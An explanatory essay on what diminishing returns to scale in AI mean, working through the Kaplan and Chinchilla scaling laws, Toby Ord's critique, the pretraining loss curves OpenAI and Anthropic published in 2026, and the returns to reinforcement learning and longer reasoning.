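# What Diminishing Returns to Scale Imply for AI Labs' Investment and for Forecasts of Capability

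## What scaling laws say and what counts as diminishing returns

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. For several years, the most dependable way to improve such a model has been to train it with more computing power. The improvement is regular enough that researchers have fitted formulas to it, called scaling laws. A scaling law relates a model's average error to the computing power used to train it, its size, or the amount of text it learned from. In all of these formulas, each further improvement requires a much larger increase in these inputs than the one before.

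AI companies and cloud providers have announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Whether that spending makes sense depends partly on how quickly returns to scale diminish, and so does the accuracy of any forecast that extrapolates from past progress. People who agree that returns are "diminishing" often mean quite different things by it.

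### Compute, training and loss

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to a summary of the same report, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*.

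Developers use compute at three stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the other methods in use mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. The second stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems or tasks and the training process rewards good answers and completed work. The third is inference, which means running the trained model. A developer pays for training once per model but for inference with every use.

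The standard measure of pretraining performance is the loss, or log-perplexity. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many positions, so lower is better. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in one early OpenAI vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. A loss of 6 is equivalent to choosing at random among about 400 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3 to choosing among about 20.

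No model can bring the loss to zero, however much it is trained, because many sentences could reasonably continue in several ways. The loss therefore has a floor, and the part above it is called the reducible loss.

### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They found that the loss fell as a power law in compute:

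L = (C_c / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute (spent as efficiently as possible), and C_c is a fitted constant. The power, 0.050, is the scaling exponent, *a*. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always changes the output by the same proportion, whatever the starting point. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or 0.966, a reduction of 3.4 per cent. A tenfold increase reduces the loss by 11 per cent. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports similar laws for the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, and for the number of training tokens, with 0.095. The formulas have no floor, though the paper notes that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero.

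In economics, returns diminish when each extra unit of an input adds less than the one before. Under the 2020 law, returns to compute diminish at every scale. After a tenfold increase in compute, one more FLOP lowers the loss by only about 9 per cent as much as it would have before.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a richer formula to more than 400 models. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they built to test their results:

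L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor. The term A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training text. A and B set the size of the two penalties, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training compute, C, is approximately 6ND, or six operations per parameter per token.

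Since compute is roughly the product of model size and data, a developer has to choose how to divide it between them. Kaplan's group had recommended putting most of any increase into size, so that a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow in equal proportion. They trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher, a model four times its size. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0. The resulting rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this is why developers often train small models on far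 more text than that.

### A million times the compute, or ninety

The philosopher Toby Ord argues for the pessimistic reading of these laws in *The Scaling Paradox* (January 2025), an essay on the website of the research organisation Forethought. Ord starts from the 2020 graph of loss against compute. Its steady downward slope is uninformative because both axes are logarithmic and have been cropped and stretched to fill the frame. The values on the axes show that the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises by a factor of a million. This matches the scaling exponent of 0.05, which implies that halving the loss requires 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or 1,048,576, times as much compute. Ord calls these "extreme diminishing returns".

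Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists usually count a problem as tractable when the compute it needs grows as a fixed power of what one asks for, but they rarely have in mind powers above 3. Ord's other examples also show compute rising steeply. GPT-3 took about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. In OpenAI's chart for its o1 model, accuracy on a hard school mathematics competition rises in a straight line only because compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

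The arithmetic is correct, but halving the loss may not be the right unit of improvement. Halving is a very large step. As the figures above show, going from 6 to 3 narrows the model's uncertainty from a draw among 400 tokens to a draw among 20. The 2020 formula also has no floor, so it treats all of the loss as error that training could in principle remove.

With the Chinchilla formula one can ask about the reducible loss instead. If the developer divides compute in the best way, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting these into the two penalties shows that both shrink at the same rate, so that

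L − E = k × C^(−a), where a = αβ/(α + β)

and k is a constant. The published exponents give a = (0.34 × 0.28)/0.62, or about 0.154. Halving the reducible loss then takes 2^(1/0.154) times the compute, which is about 90.

Even this figure is less certain than it looks. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published graph and found that the reported formula did not fit them well. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the published exponents made the fit worse. Their fit has a higher floor, 1.82, with α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. That raises the compute exponent to about 0.178 and reduces the compute needed to halve the reducible loss to about 49 times the starting amount.

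| What one halves | Source of the fit | Compute exponent | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | Kaplan and colleagues | 0.050 | about 1,000,000 times |
| Reducible loss | Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | about 90 times |
| Reducible loss | Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | about 49 times |

The same result can look good or bad depending on whether it is measured by reducible loss or total loss. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training, the 2024 fit gives a total loss of about 1.97, of which 0.16 is reducible. Using 49 times the compute would halve the reducible part, but the total would fall only 4 per cent, to about 1.90. No amount of compute could halve the total, because half of 1.97 is less than the irreducible loss.

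Ord also argues that the Chinchilla results make returns to scale look worse. The curve of loss against compute bends even on logarithmic axes, so improving quality takes more compute than a power law would predict. A floor on loss produces this bend, and subtracting the floor largely straightens the line. Ord's description therefore holds for total loss, while reducible loss, the part above the floor, follows the milder exponent.

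Which of the two measures matters more depends on whether the last reductions in loss before the floor bring abilities that people want. There is some evidence that they do. A comment on the LessWrong post *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* cites experiments in which researchers retrained predictive models to classify things, and the models kept getting better at it as their loss approached the floor. Reducible loss is therefore the more sensible measure for most purposes, although it is only an indirect measure of usefulness and an even less direct one of revenue.

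These exponents can vary with training conditions, so the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model. Extrapolation is riskier still. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other curves that matched the same runs at least as well. When extended to as much as 300 times the largest compute in the data, the curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Part of that spread comes from imperfect fitting, which better methods can reduce. But the uncertainty is comparable in size to the 90-fold figure itself, so anyone planning a run far larger than past ones should work with a range of curves.

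### Three claims under one name

In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner wrote *The importance of diminishing returns* on the website Econlib, after Bloomberg reported that a new OpenAI model had fallen short of the company's hopes. Sumner compared a language model to a student of economics. A student who has absorbed ten good textbooks would learn something from a hundred more, but would not know ten times as much, and probably not even twice as much. The Bloomberg story seemed to confirm that AI had reached this stage.

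Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied in the comments that everyone in the field already knew this, and that researchers had measured the diminishing returns in detail and were using the measurements to design their models. "The returns have always diminished, right from the start," Gwern wrote. To Gwern, the rumours were interesting because they hinted at a problem beyond the decline that the power laws predicted. Gwern's later note, *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, says that people who use the phrase really mean results worse than an extrapolation of the known laws.

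So there are at least two claims here, and a third often travels with them.

1. **The known law is one of diminishing returns.** This has been true since 2020 and follows from the formula. A new model that needed ten times the compute for a modest gain is no evidence of a change.
2. **Results are falling below the law.** This is a claim about a gap between prediction and outcome. Testing it takes a forecast of the loss made before the run, the compute actually spent, and the loss that came out. Given how widely equally good fits can diverge, a small miss far outside the range of past runs would prove little.
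3. **Progress per year is slowing.** This concerns the calendar, and it depends on how fast inputs grow as well as on the law.

The second claim is easy to make too quickly. Gwern listed several things that the 2024 rumours could have meant. Training might have broken down, or it might have run normally and produced a higher loss than forecast. The new model might have had only about ten times GPT-4's compute, in which case one should expect a subtle improvement. The loss might have matched the forecast while test scores did not improve, or test scores might have risen while users noticed no difference. Strictly speaking, the scaling law fails only if the loss is above the forecast for the compute actually used.

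For the third claim a little arithmetic helps. If compute grows by a factor g each year and the law holds, the reducible loss shrinks by a factor of g^a each year. The relevant quantity is effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by gains in the efficiency of methods and data. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year and that algorithmic progress was cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold, as Ord reports. Together they make effective compute grow about twelvefold. (Ord holds that such progress lowers the cost of every result without making returns diminish any more slowly, which is a separate dispute.)

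If a = 0.154, for example, twelvefold annual growth removes about 32 per cent of the remaining reducible loss each year, fourfold growth 19 per cent, and twofold growth 10 per cent. A drop in growth from twelvefold to fourfold or twofold would therefore slow progress sharply even if every model stayed exactly on the law. Conversely, a company whose models did worse than the law predicts could hide this for a while by increasing its spending faster.

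Recent experience shows that one of the first and third claims can be true without the other. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of code had fallen about seven times faster per year since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This faster yearly progress is consistent with diminishing returns to compute.

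### Why the labs scaled up anyway

The people who knew the scaling laws best were the keenest to spend, despite the apparently poor returns. Ord's explanation starts with how much room there was to increase spending. In 2020, the largest training runs were cheap by the standards of a large company, which could fund even a run thousands of times larger. A lab could therefore still make a lot of progress, even if performance improved slowly with scale.

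Ord estimates that training GPT-2 took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP is 25,000 times larger. Ignoring better algorithms, that increase would cut the total loss by 40 per cent under the 2020 law, and the reducible loss by 79 per cent with the original Chinchilla exponent.

Predictability also encouraged investment. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2023), the AI researcher Sam Bowman called scaling laws a powerful tool for driving investment, because a team could propose a project costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that it would produce something valuable. A project whose costs rise steeply but predictably is easier to finance than an untested idea.

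Ord points out that a successful project might replace more than half of all human labour and bring forward discoveries that would otherwise take centuries, so even an enormous investment could be worth its cost. The financial return might also rise much faster than the technical measures do. If it rose faster than in proportion to compute, each extra dollar would earn more than the last, and one would expect a few companies each to invest as much as they could.

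In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources spent on training and running it, which means diminishing returns. But he also wrote that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", as Windows Central's *Sam Altman says AI prices will drop 10x yearly* reported. An exponential cancels out a logarithm, so if both statements were true, value would eventually exceed cost however large the models became. Measurements support the first statement, but the second is much closer to a conjecture, and most of the commercial case depends on it.

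But a lab does not have to settle that question all at once. According to Ord, if each generation of models earns enough to pay for training the next, the process can continue until something other than money stops it, such as a shortage of electricity, chips or text. Some people at the labs hope that models will by then be good enough to find better algorithms themselves.

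## What the evidence shows about returns to pretraining

In principle, a lab can easily test whether the scaling laws still hold for its largest training runs. It trains a series of small models by one method, each with more compute than the last, and measures their losses on a fixed body of text that none of its models has seen. It then fits a curve to those losses, uses the curve to predict the loss of a much larger run, and records the prediction before that run begins. Returns have become worse than the law predicts only if the larger run's loss is above the recorded prediction.

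This test needs results plotted against compute, but almost all the public evidence is plotted against dates. Suppose two labs' models follow the same scaling law, with the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154. One lab doubles its training compute every year for three years. The other keeps its compute constant for two years and then multiplies it by eight in the third. Both cut their reducible loss by 27 per cent over the three years, but the first lab's falls by about 10 per cent a year, while the second lab's stays flat for two years and then drops sharply. Anyone who saw only the dates might conclude that the second lab had stalled and then made a breakthrough.

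The choice of text matters too, because a model that has memorised a passage predicts it well without having learned anything general. According to Weights & Biases, a machine-learning tools company, public test questions had become unreliable when OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, because the same questions or close variants often appear in training data. The team relied more on the model's loss on internal data kept out of training, such as OpenAI's own code.

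### The slowdown of 2024 and 2025

Outsiders could not run this test using Bloomberg's November 2024 report about OpenAI's disappointing new model. Most of the other evidence at the time was indirect. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* noted that for about a year the leading labs had been releasing smaller models with surprisingly strong performance, but no bigger models that were dramatically better than the previous best. Anthropic, for example, released the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and promised small and large versions later that year, but it only ever released the small one.

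A lab's decision not to release a large model is weak evidence about returns to training. The lab may hold the model back because the training went badly, because the model costs too much to run, or because a smaller one already does most of what customers will pay for.

In February 2025 OpenAI released a larger model, GPT-4.5, and many users found the improvement small. Losses OpenAI published late in 2026 allow a partial check on that impression. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 on OpenAI's own code, against 0.904 for the earlier GPT-4o, so GPT-4.5 predicted that code better. Outsiders cannot tell whether the improvement was as large as a scaling law would have forecast, because OpenAI has not disclosed the compute used for either model.

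OpenAI then seems to have stopped pushing in this direction for a while. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the stages after pretraining.

One account from inside the company puts the pause down to economics. *The Open Road* (2025), a blog post, reproduces a short summary of an interview with Lukasz Kaiser, an OpenAI researcher. On this account, OpenAI had devoted all its compute to training around the time of GPT-4. When ChatGPT became popular, the company needed its chips to serve users, so it turned to more efficient models that could match the capability of larger ones. Many more chips were due in 2026, and very large training runs would come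 back with them. The summary is second-hand, and an employee has reasons to deny that the company has hit a wall. But the explanation is plausible, and it included a prediction that one can now check. (The summary also placed pretraining "at the top of the S-curve", where further gains come slowly. That part fits the losses of 2026 rather badly.)

### Thirteen models on one body of code

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models, the models after pretraining and before any RL. Labs rarely release these figures. Pachocki wanted to establish loss as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards, and decided that this outweighed the help it would give competitors.

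The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's codebase that the company held out of training. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 机器之心 gives those of several later models. The table's last column converts each loss into the probability that the model typically assigned to the correct next token (the geometric mean over the whole text).

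| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | about 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | about 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% |

The models o1 and o3 owe their advantage over GPT-4o to RL, which is why their losses hardly differ from its loss.

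Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to these losses by release date and estimated from the data where the lines should meet. The break came in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit.

The factor of seven depends on how one draws the lines. METR puts the range at roughly four to ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll. Part of the difficulty is that GPT-4.5 had already reached a loss of 0.876 in early 2025, and most of the models that followed it did worse. The lowest loss so far fell by about 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by about 0.067 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, four times as fast. If one starts instead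 from GPT-3.5 and dates it to the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, the earlier rate is about 0.05 a year, and the later rate is only about a third faster.

Even so, the record hardly moved between GPT-4.5 and the start of 2026, then dropped by more than 0.1 within a year. How we describe this change matters, because a steady trend that suddenly became seven times steeper would call for a new cause, while a quick drop after a year of no progress might only mean that OpenAI resumed something it had stopped.

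If effective compute grows at a steady rate, a scaling law predicts that the reducible loss shrinks by a constant proportion each year, so the absolute yearly fall gets smaller over time. A loss curve that steepens therefore means that effective compute grew faster than before, unless the measurement changed.

OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative capabilities at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about five months at the faster of the two rates, or in nearly three years at the slower one.

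### Anthropic's curve

Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own loss curve in an essay by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and lead author on the 2020 scaling laws paper. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) doubts that loss would work as a limit on AI development, but calls it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

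Anthropic's models start at a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus reached 0.295 in early 2024, and three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from June 2024 to February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279. In 2026 the loss fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Three unreleased models reached 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November.

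Only the shapes of the labs' loss curves are comparable, because each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Anthropic's 0.225 and OpenAI's 0.732 therefore don't show that Anthropic's models predict three times as well. Units alone can make a large difference. In a hypothetical case where text averages four characters per token, a loss of 0.90 per token equals 0.225 per character. The data matter too, since some text is easier to predict and has a lower minimum loss. Equal falls in loss on two different datasets need not represent equal progress.

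Anthropic's curve gives only modest support to the idea of a general acceleration. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then roughly twice as fast, by about 0.043 a year, from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model of November. At least half of that difference comes from the unreleased models. Without them, the curve ends at Fable 5.2, and the rate for 2026 is about 0.031 a year using the September launch date that 机器之心 gives, or about 0.022 using the date of Anthropic's announcement in November. Unreleased models also tend to make the end of such a curve look steep, because a lab can measure them months before they would be released.

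METR reads the two curves similarly. According to Techkoll's summary of METR's updated analysis, Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be clearer for OpenAI partly because its loss was fairly flat in the years before, while Anthropic's kept declining.

### Could the break be an artefact?

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how OpenAI made its measurements. thezvi, who reports this, thinks it unlikely but possible, and adds that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. The small size is less of a problem when comparing models, because they are all tested on the same passages. An unusually hard or easy sample shifts every loss in the same direction and leaves the differences between models largely intact. A sample that happened to suit the newer models in particular would be a bigger problem.

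Ord has raised a similar objection about code. Labs have trained their models on more and more code, so a newer model might do better on a test made of code without being a better predictor in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence on this. Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight models, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. All the text dated from after the models were trained. The losses on the three collections correlated strongly, and Ivanov's main results hardly changed when one collection was substituted for another.

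This weakens the objection but does not refute it. Ivanov's models do not include OpenAI's, and the correlations were less reliable between individual datasets than between the three collections. OpenAI could have changed its mixture of training text more abruptly in 2026 than other developers did. Gains on code would still be real if that were the cause. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, lists choosing how much code to include among the unglamorous improvements that still make pretraining better. Such gains are progress for a customer who wants software written, but they exaggerate how fast general prediction is improving.

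Changes in the training procedure could also affect the loss. 机器之心 reports several examples from Kaplan's essay, including the schedule for shrinking each adjustment to the model towards the end of training, and differences in format between the test text and the training text. Kaplan worries that these could make a lab's loss look worse without making the finished product worse. But the reverse changes would make the loss look better, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its procedure stayed the same throughout the series.

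A more specific possible explanation is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI moved to one with a larger vocabulary when it introduced GPT-4o, and thezvi notes that the published losses may not correct for this. With a larger vocabulary, each token tends to cover more text, so the same file has fewer tokens and each is harder to guess. Suppose, for illustration, that the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens. A model exactly as good as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.958, compared with GPT-4's 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 in the old units, a clear improvement where the graph shows almost none.

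The change of tokenizer cannot have caused the break, because it came with GPT-4o in May 2024, nearly two years before the break. But it could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Correcting for it would make the slow years look less slow and reduce the contrast with 2026. The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens, since those counts do not depend on how the text is tokenized.

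Measurement problems could thus explain some of the factor of seven, but probably not all of it, because the record fell by 0.115 between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's loss, on different data, also fell.

### What could have caused it

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up, as the LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI was widely understood to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, described a new model, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's lines meet at almost exactly that date. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, while outsiders usually estimate that a lab's largest training runs take three or four months. On those estimates, OpenAI had time to fix its problems with pretraining, apply the accumulated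 research, and then train one or more larger models on compute that earlier runs had left unused.

gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but treats it as the null hypothesis, the ordinary account that any more dramatic one has to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out. The criticism has force. Two separate things are at work in this account. One is a backlog of better methods, which lowers the loss for a given amount of compute. The other is a backlog of hardware, which lets a lab move further along the curve it is already on. Neither requires returns to compute to have improved.

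A rough calculation makes the slow years look like the anomaly. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss floor for OpenAI's code is 0.5 and that the Chinchilla exponent applies. Effective compute then needs to grow only about 1.4-fold a year for the loss to fall by 0.022 a year from GPT-4's level, but about 25-fold a year for it to fall by 0.156. Epoch AI's estimate for the field as a whole, as Ord reported it, was about twelvefold. The fast-period estimate depends heavily on the assumed floor, ranging from about 11-fold with a floor of 0.4 to about 120-fold with 0.6, while the slow-period estimate stays between 1.3 and 1.6 across all three floors. So if the law held at all, OpenAI's base models were improving in 2024 and 2025 as though their effective compute had hardly grown. This agrees with Kaiser's account and is what one would expect of a company that had moved its chips to other work.

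Anthropic provides the better evidence for improved methods. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and another author of the 2020 scaling laws, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them far less. These included models that advanced the frontier. Kaplan explains this by saying that algorithmic progress has come to dominate, so much so that a model's loss now predicts its capability much better than its training compute does. He thinks a developer might even stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

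By Kaplan's own account, compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because labs need it for experiments, for generating training data and for RL. A lab that spends heavily on experiments to find a better method is still using compute to lower loss. But a scaling law includes only the compute used in the final run, so it leaves out the compute used in those experiments. Anyone judging a lab's total spending by the return on its largest run would miss this contribution.

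A more consequential possibility is that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research themselves. If so, the acceleration might compound, with each model helping to produce the next one sooner. There is little public evidence on this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the question with unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about it.

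A base model that came out in February or March 2026 rests on research from 2025 and earlier, when AI tools were weaker, so AI assistance is unlikely to have started the break, though it could well have contributed to the later part of the fall. If labs are catching up, the loss should fall more slowly once they have used their stored ideas and spare hardware, whereas acceleration by AI should continue and appear at every lab with strong internal models. Anthropic's milder curve slightly favours catching up, since Anthropic has strong internal models and seems to have had a smaller backlog. But three unreleased models and a few months of data are too little to rely on heavily.

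OpenAI's break probably owes much to deferred research and scaling, along with real improvements in method that Anthropic shares. It is unclear how much AI assistance contributed.

### The missing compute figures

Raschka took OpenAI's chart as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued, and asked to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. The chart supports that conclusion, since losses are still falling. But measuring the return on each unit of compute requires the plot Raschka asked for, which neither lab has published.

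Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss on OpenAI's code fell from 0.902 to 0.761. If we again assume, for illustration, a floor of 0.5, the reducible loss fell by 35 per cent. The table shows the scaling exponent this fall would imply under three invented figures for the increase in physical compute.

| Assumed increase in training compute | Implied exponent | Compared with the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154 |
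|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.31 | Much better returns |
| 17 times | 0.15 | The same returns |
| 100 times | 0.09 | Clearly worse returns |

The same published losses are thus compatible with returns that have improved, held steady or worsened. They could be disappointing if OpenAI built an enormous new model to reach them, or impressive if it found better methods, and the chart doesn't show which explanation is right.

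Anthropic's disclosures narrow the range a little, but they only set upper limits on training compute. The company told Willison (2025) that it would not count Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 10^26 FLOP model, and that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Most 2026 Claude models also fall below 10^26 FLOP. Two models below that limit might differ in compute by a factor of fifty or not at all, so one cannot calculate the return to compute from their losses.

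People will continue to misjudge returns to scale if they track capability by date. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to 机器之心. That delay may well flatten the next stretch of Anthropic's capability curve, which would not be evidence of diminishing returns to scale.

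Each new generation of models uses better methods as well as more compute, so even with published compute figures, a trend line through successive generations would mix the two effects. To separate them, a lab would have to publish a series of runs using one method at several scales, along with the forecast it made from them for the large run. A lab that uses scaling laws to plan its runs will already have both.

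## Returns to reinforcement learning and to longer reasoning

After pretraining, a lab can use more compute to improve a model's performance by doing more RL or by letting the finished model run longer on each problem. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and each token in that chain takes compute to generate. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect either use of compute.

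### Reading the charts

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it showed the returns to both on a pair of charts. Each plots accuracy on the AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic axis. One chart varies the compute spent on RL and the other varies the compute o1 spent while answering. In both, the points lie close to a straight line, which on such an axis has the form

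score = m + b × log10(C)

where C is the compute, m is the score at one unit of compute, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. Equal gains therefore cost equal multiples. Suppose b is 30 points and a score of 20 per cent takes one unit of compute. A score of 50 per cent then takes ten units, and 80 per cent takes a hundred. The first 30 points need nine extra units and the next 30 need ninety, though on the chart the two steps look the same.

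The line cannot stay straight forever, because no score can exceed 100 per cent. It is presumably the middle of an S-shaped curve, so we can infer little about the ends from a multiple measured in the middle.

### Ord's exchange rate

OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but each chart seems to cover about a hundredfold range. Toby Ord's *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (October 2025) uses that range to calculate how much RL compute must increase to match the gain from a given increase in reasoning tokens.

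On the chart for reasoning, o1's score rises from about 20 to 80 per cent with a hundredfold increase in compute, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. Ord finds much the same slope for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of the AIME, and for several OpenAI models on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. On the RL chart, a hundredfold increase in compute raises o1's score from about 33 to 66 per cent, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. A later chart, from the launch of o3, shows a rise from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, or 15.5 points for each tenfold increase. Both RL slopes are roughly half the slope for reasoning.

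Ten times the RL therefore improves performance about as much as 10^(16/30), or 3.4, times as many reasoning tokens. Ord treats the ratio of slopes as one half, so the equivalent increase in tokens is the square root of the increase in RL. Ten times the RL then matches about three times the tokens, and 10,000 times the RL matches a hundred times the tokens.

Comparisons between finished models fit the rule. The o3 model had about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it. o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions. The first comparison tests the rule, but the second is much weaker evidence because Ord did not know how much RL GPT-5 had received and inferred a further tenfold increase from the rule itself.

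The poor returns plausibly come from how little feedback RL provides. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

Scaling up RL still took little compute for the benefit it brought, because labs started with so little RL. The table sets pretraining compute at 1 and increases RL compute tenfold at each step. Under Ord's rule, every step brings the same benefit, equal to that of using about 3.2 times as many reasoning tokens.

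| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord uses numbers like those in the first two rows to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. xAI had apparently reached the third row by July 2025, when its launch chart for Grok 4 showed about as much compute going to RL as to pretraining. Beyond that point, increasing RL compute tenfold raises the total cost of training by close to tenfold.

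Ord also estimated how much RL compute would have to grow for RL alone to match the jump between successive GPT generations, which took roughly a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. According to two earlier estimates, one by Epoch AI, matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about a thousandfold increase in inference compute. By the square-root rule, RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to produce the same gain. Since pretraining also seemed to have stalled, Ord concluded that longer reasoning was the only form of compute scaling left.

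### How far to trust the rate

The evidence comes mostly from one company and one mathematics competition, and neither OpenAI's charts nor xAI's had numbers on the compute axis. The millionfold figure is especially unreliable because it is the square of an uncertain number. If the right multiple for inference were 300 instead of 1,000, the RL figure would drop to 90,000, and if it were 3,000, the RL figure would rise to 9 million.

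More fundamentally, the exchange rate holds only while both curves are still rising. Ord notes that on some benchmarks longer reasoning stops helping at scores well below 80 per cent. Once that happens, extra tokens cannot replace better training, and RL that raises the plateau is worth more than the rate implies. This matters most for the long tasks that customers would pay most to hand over.

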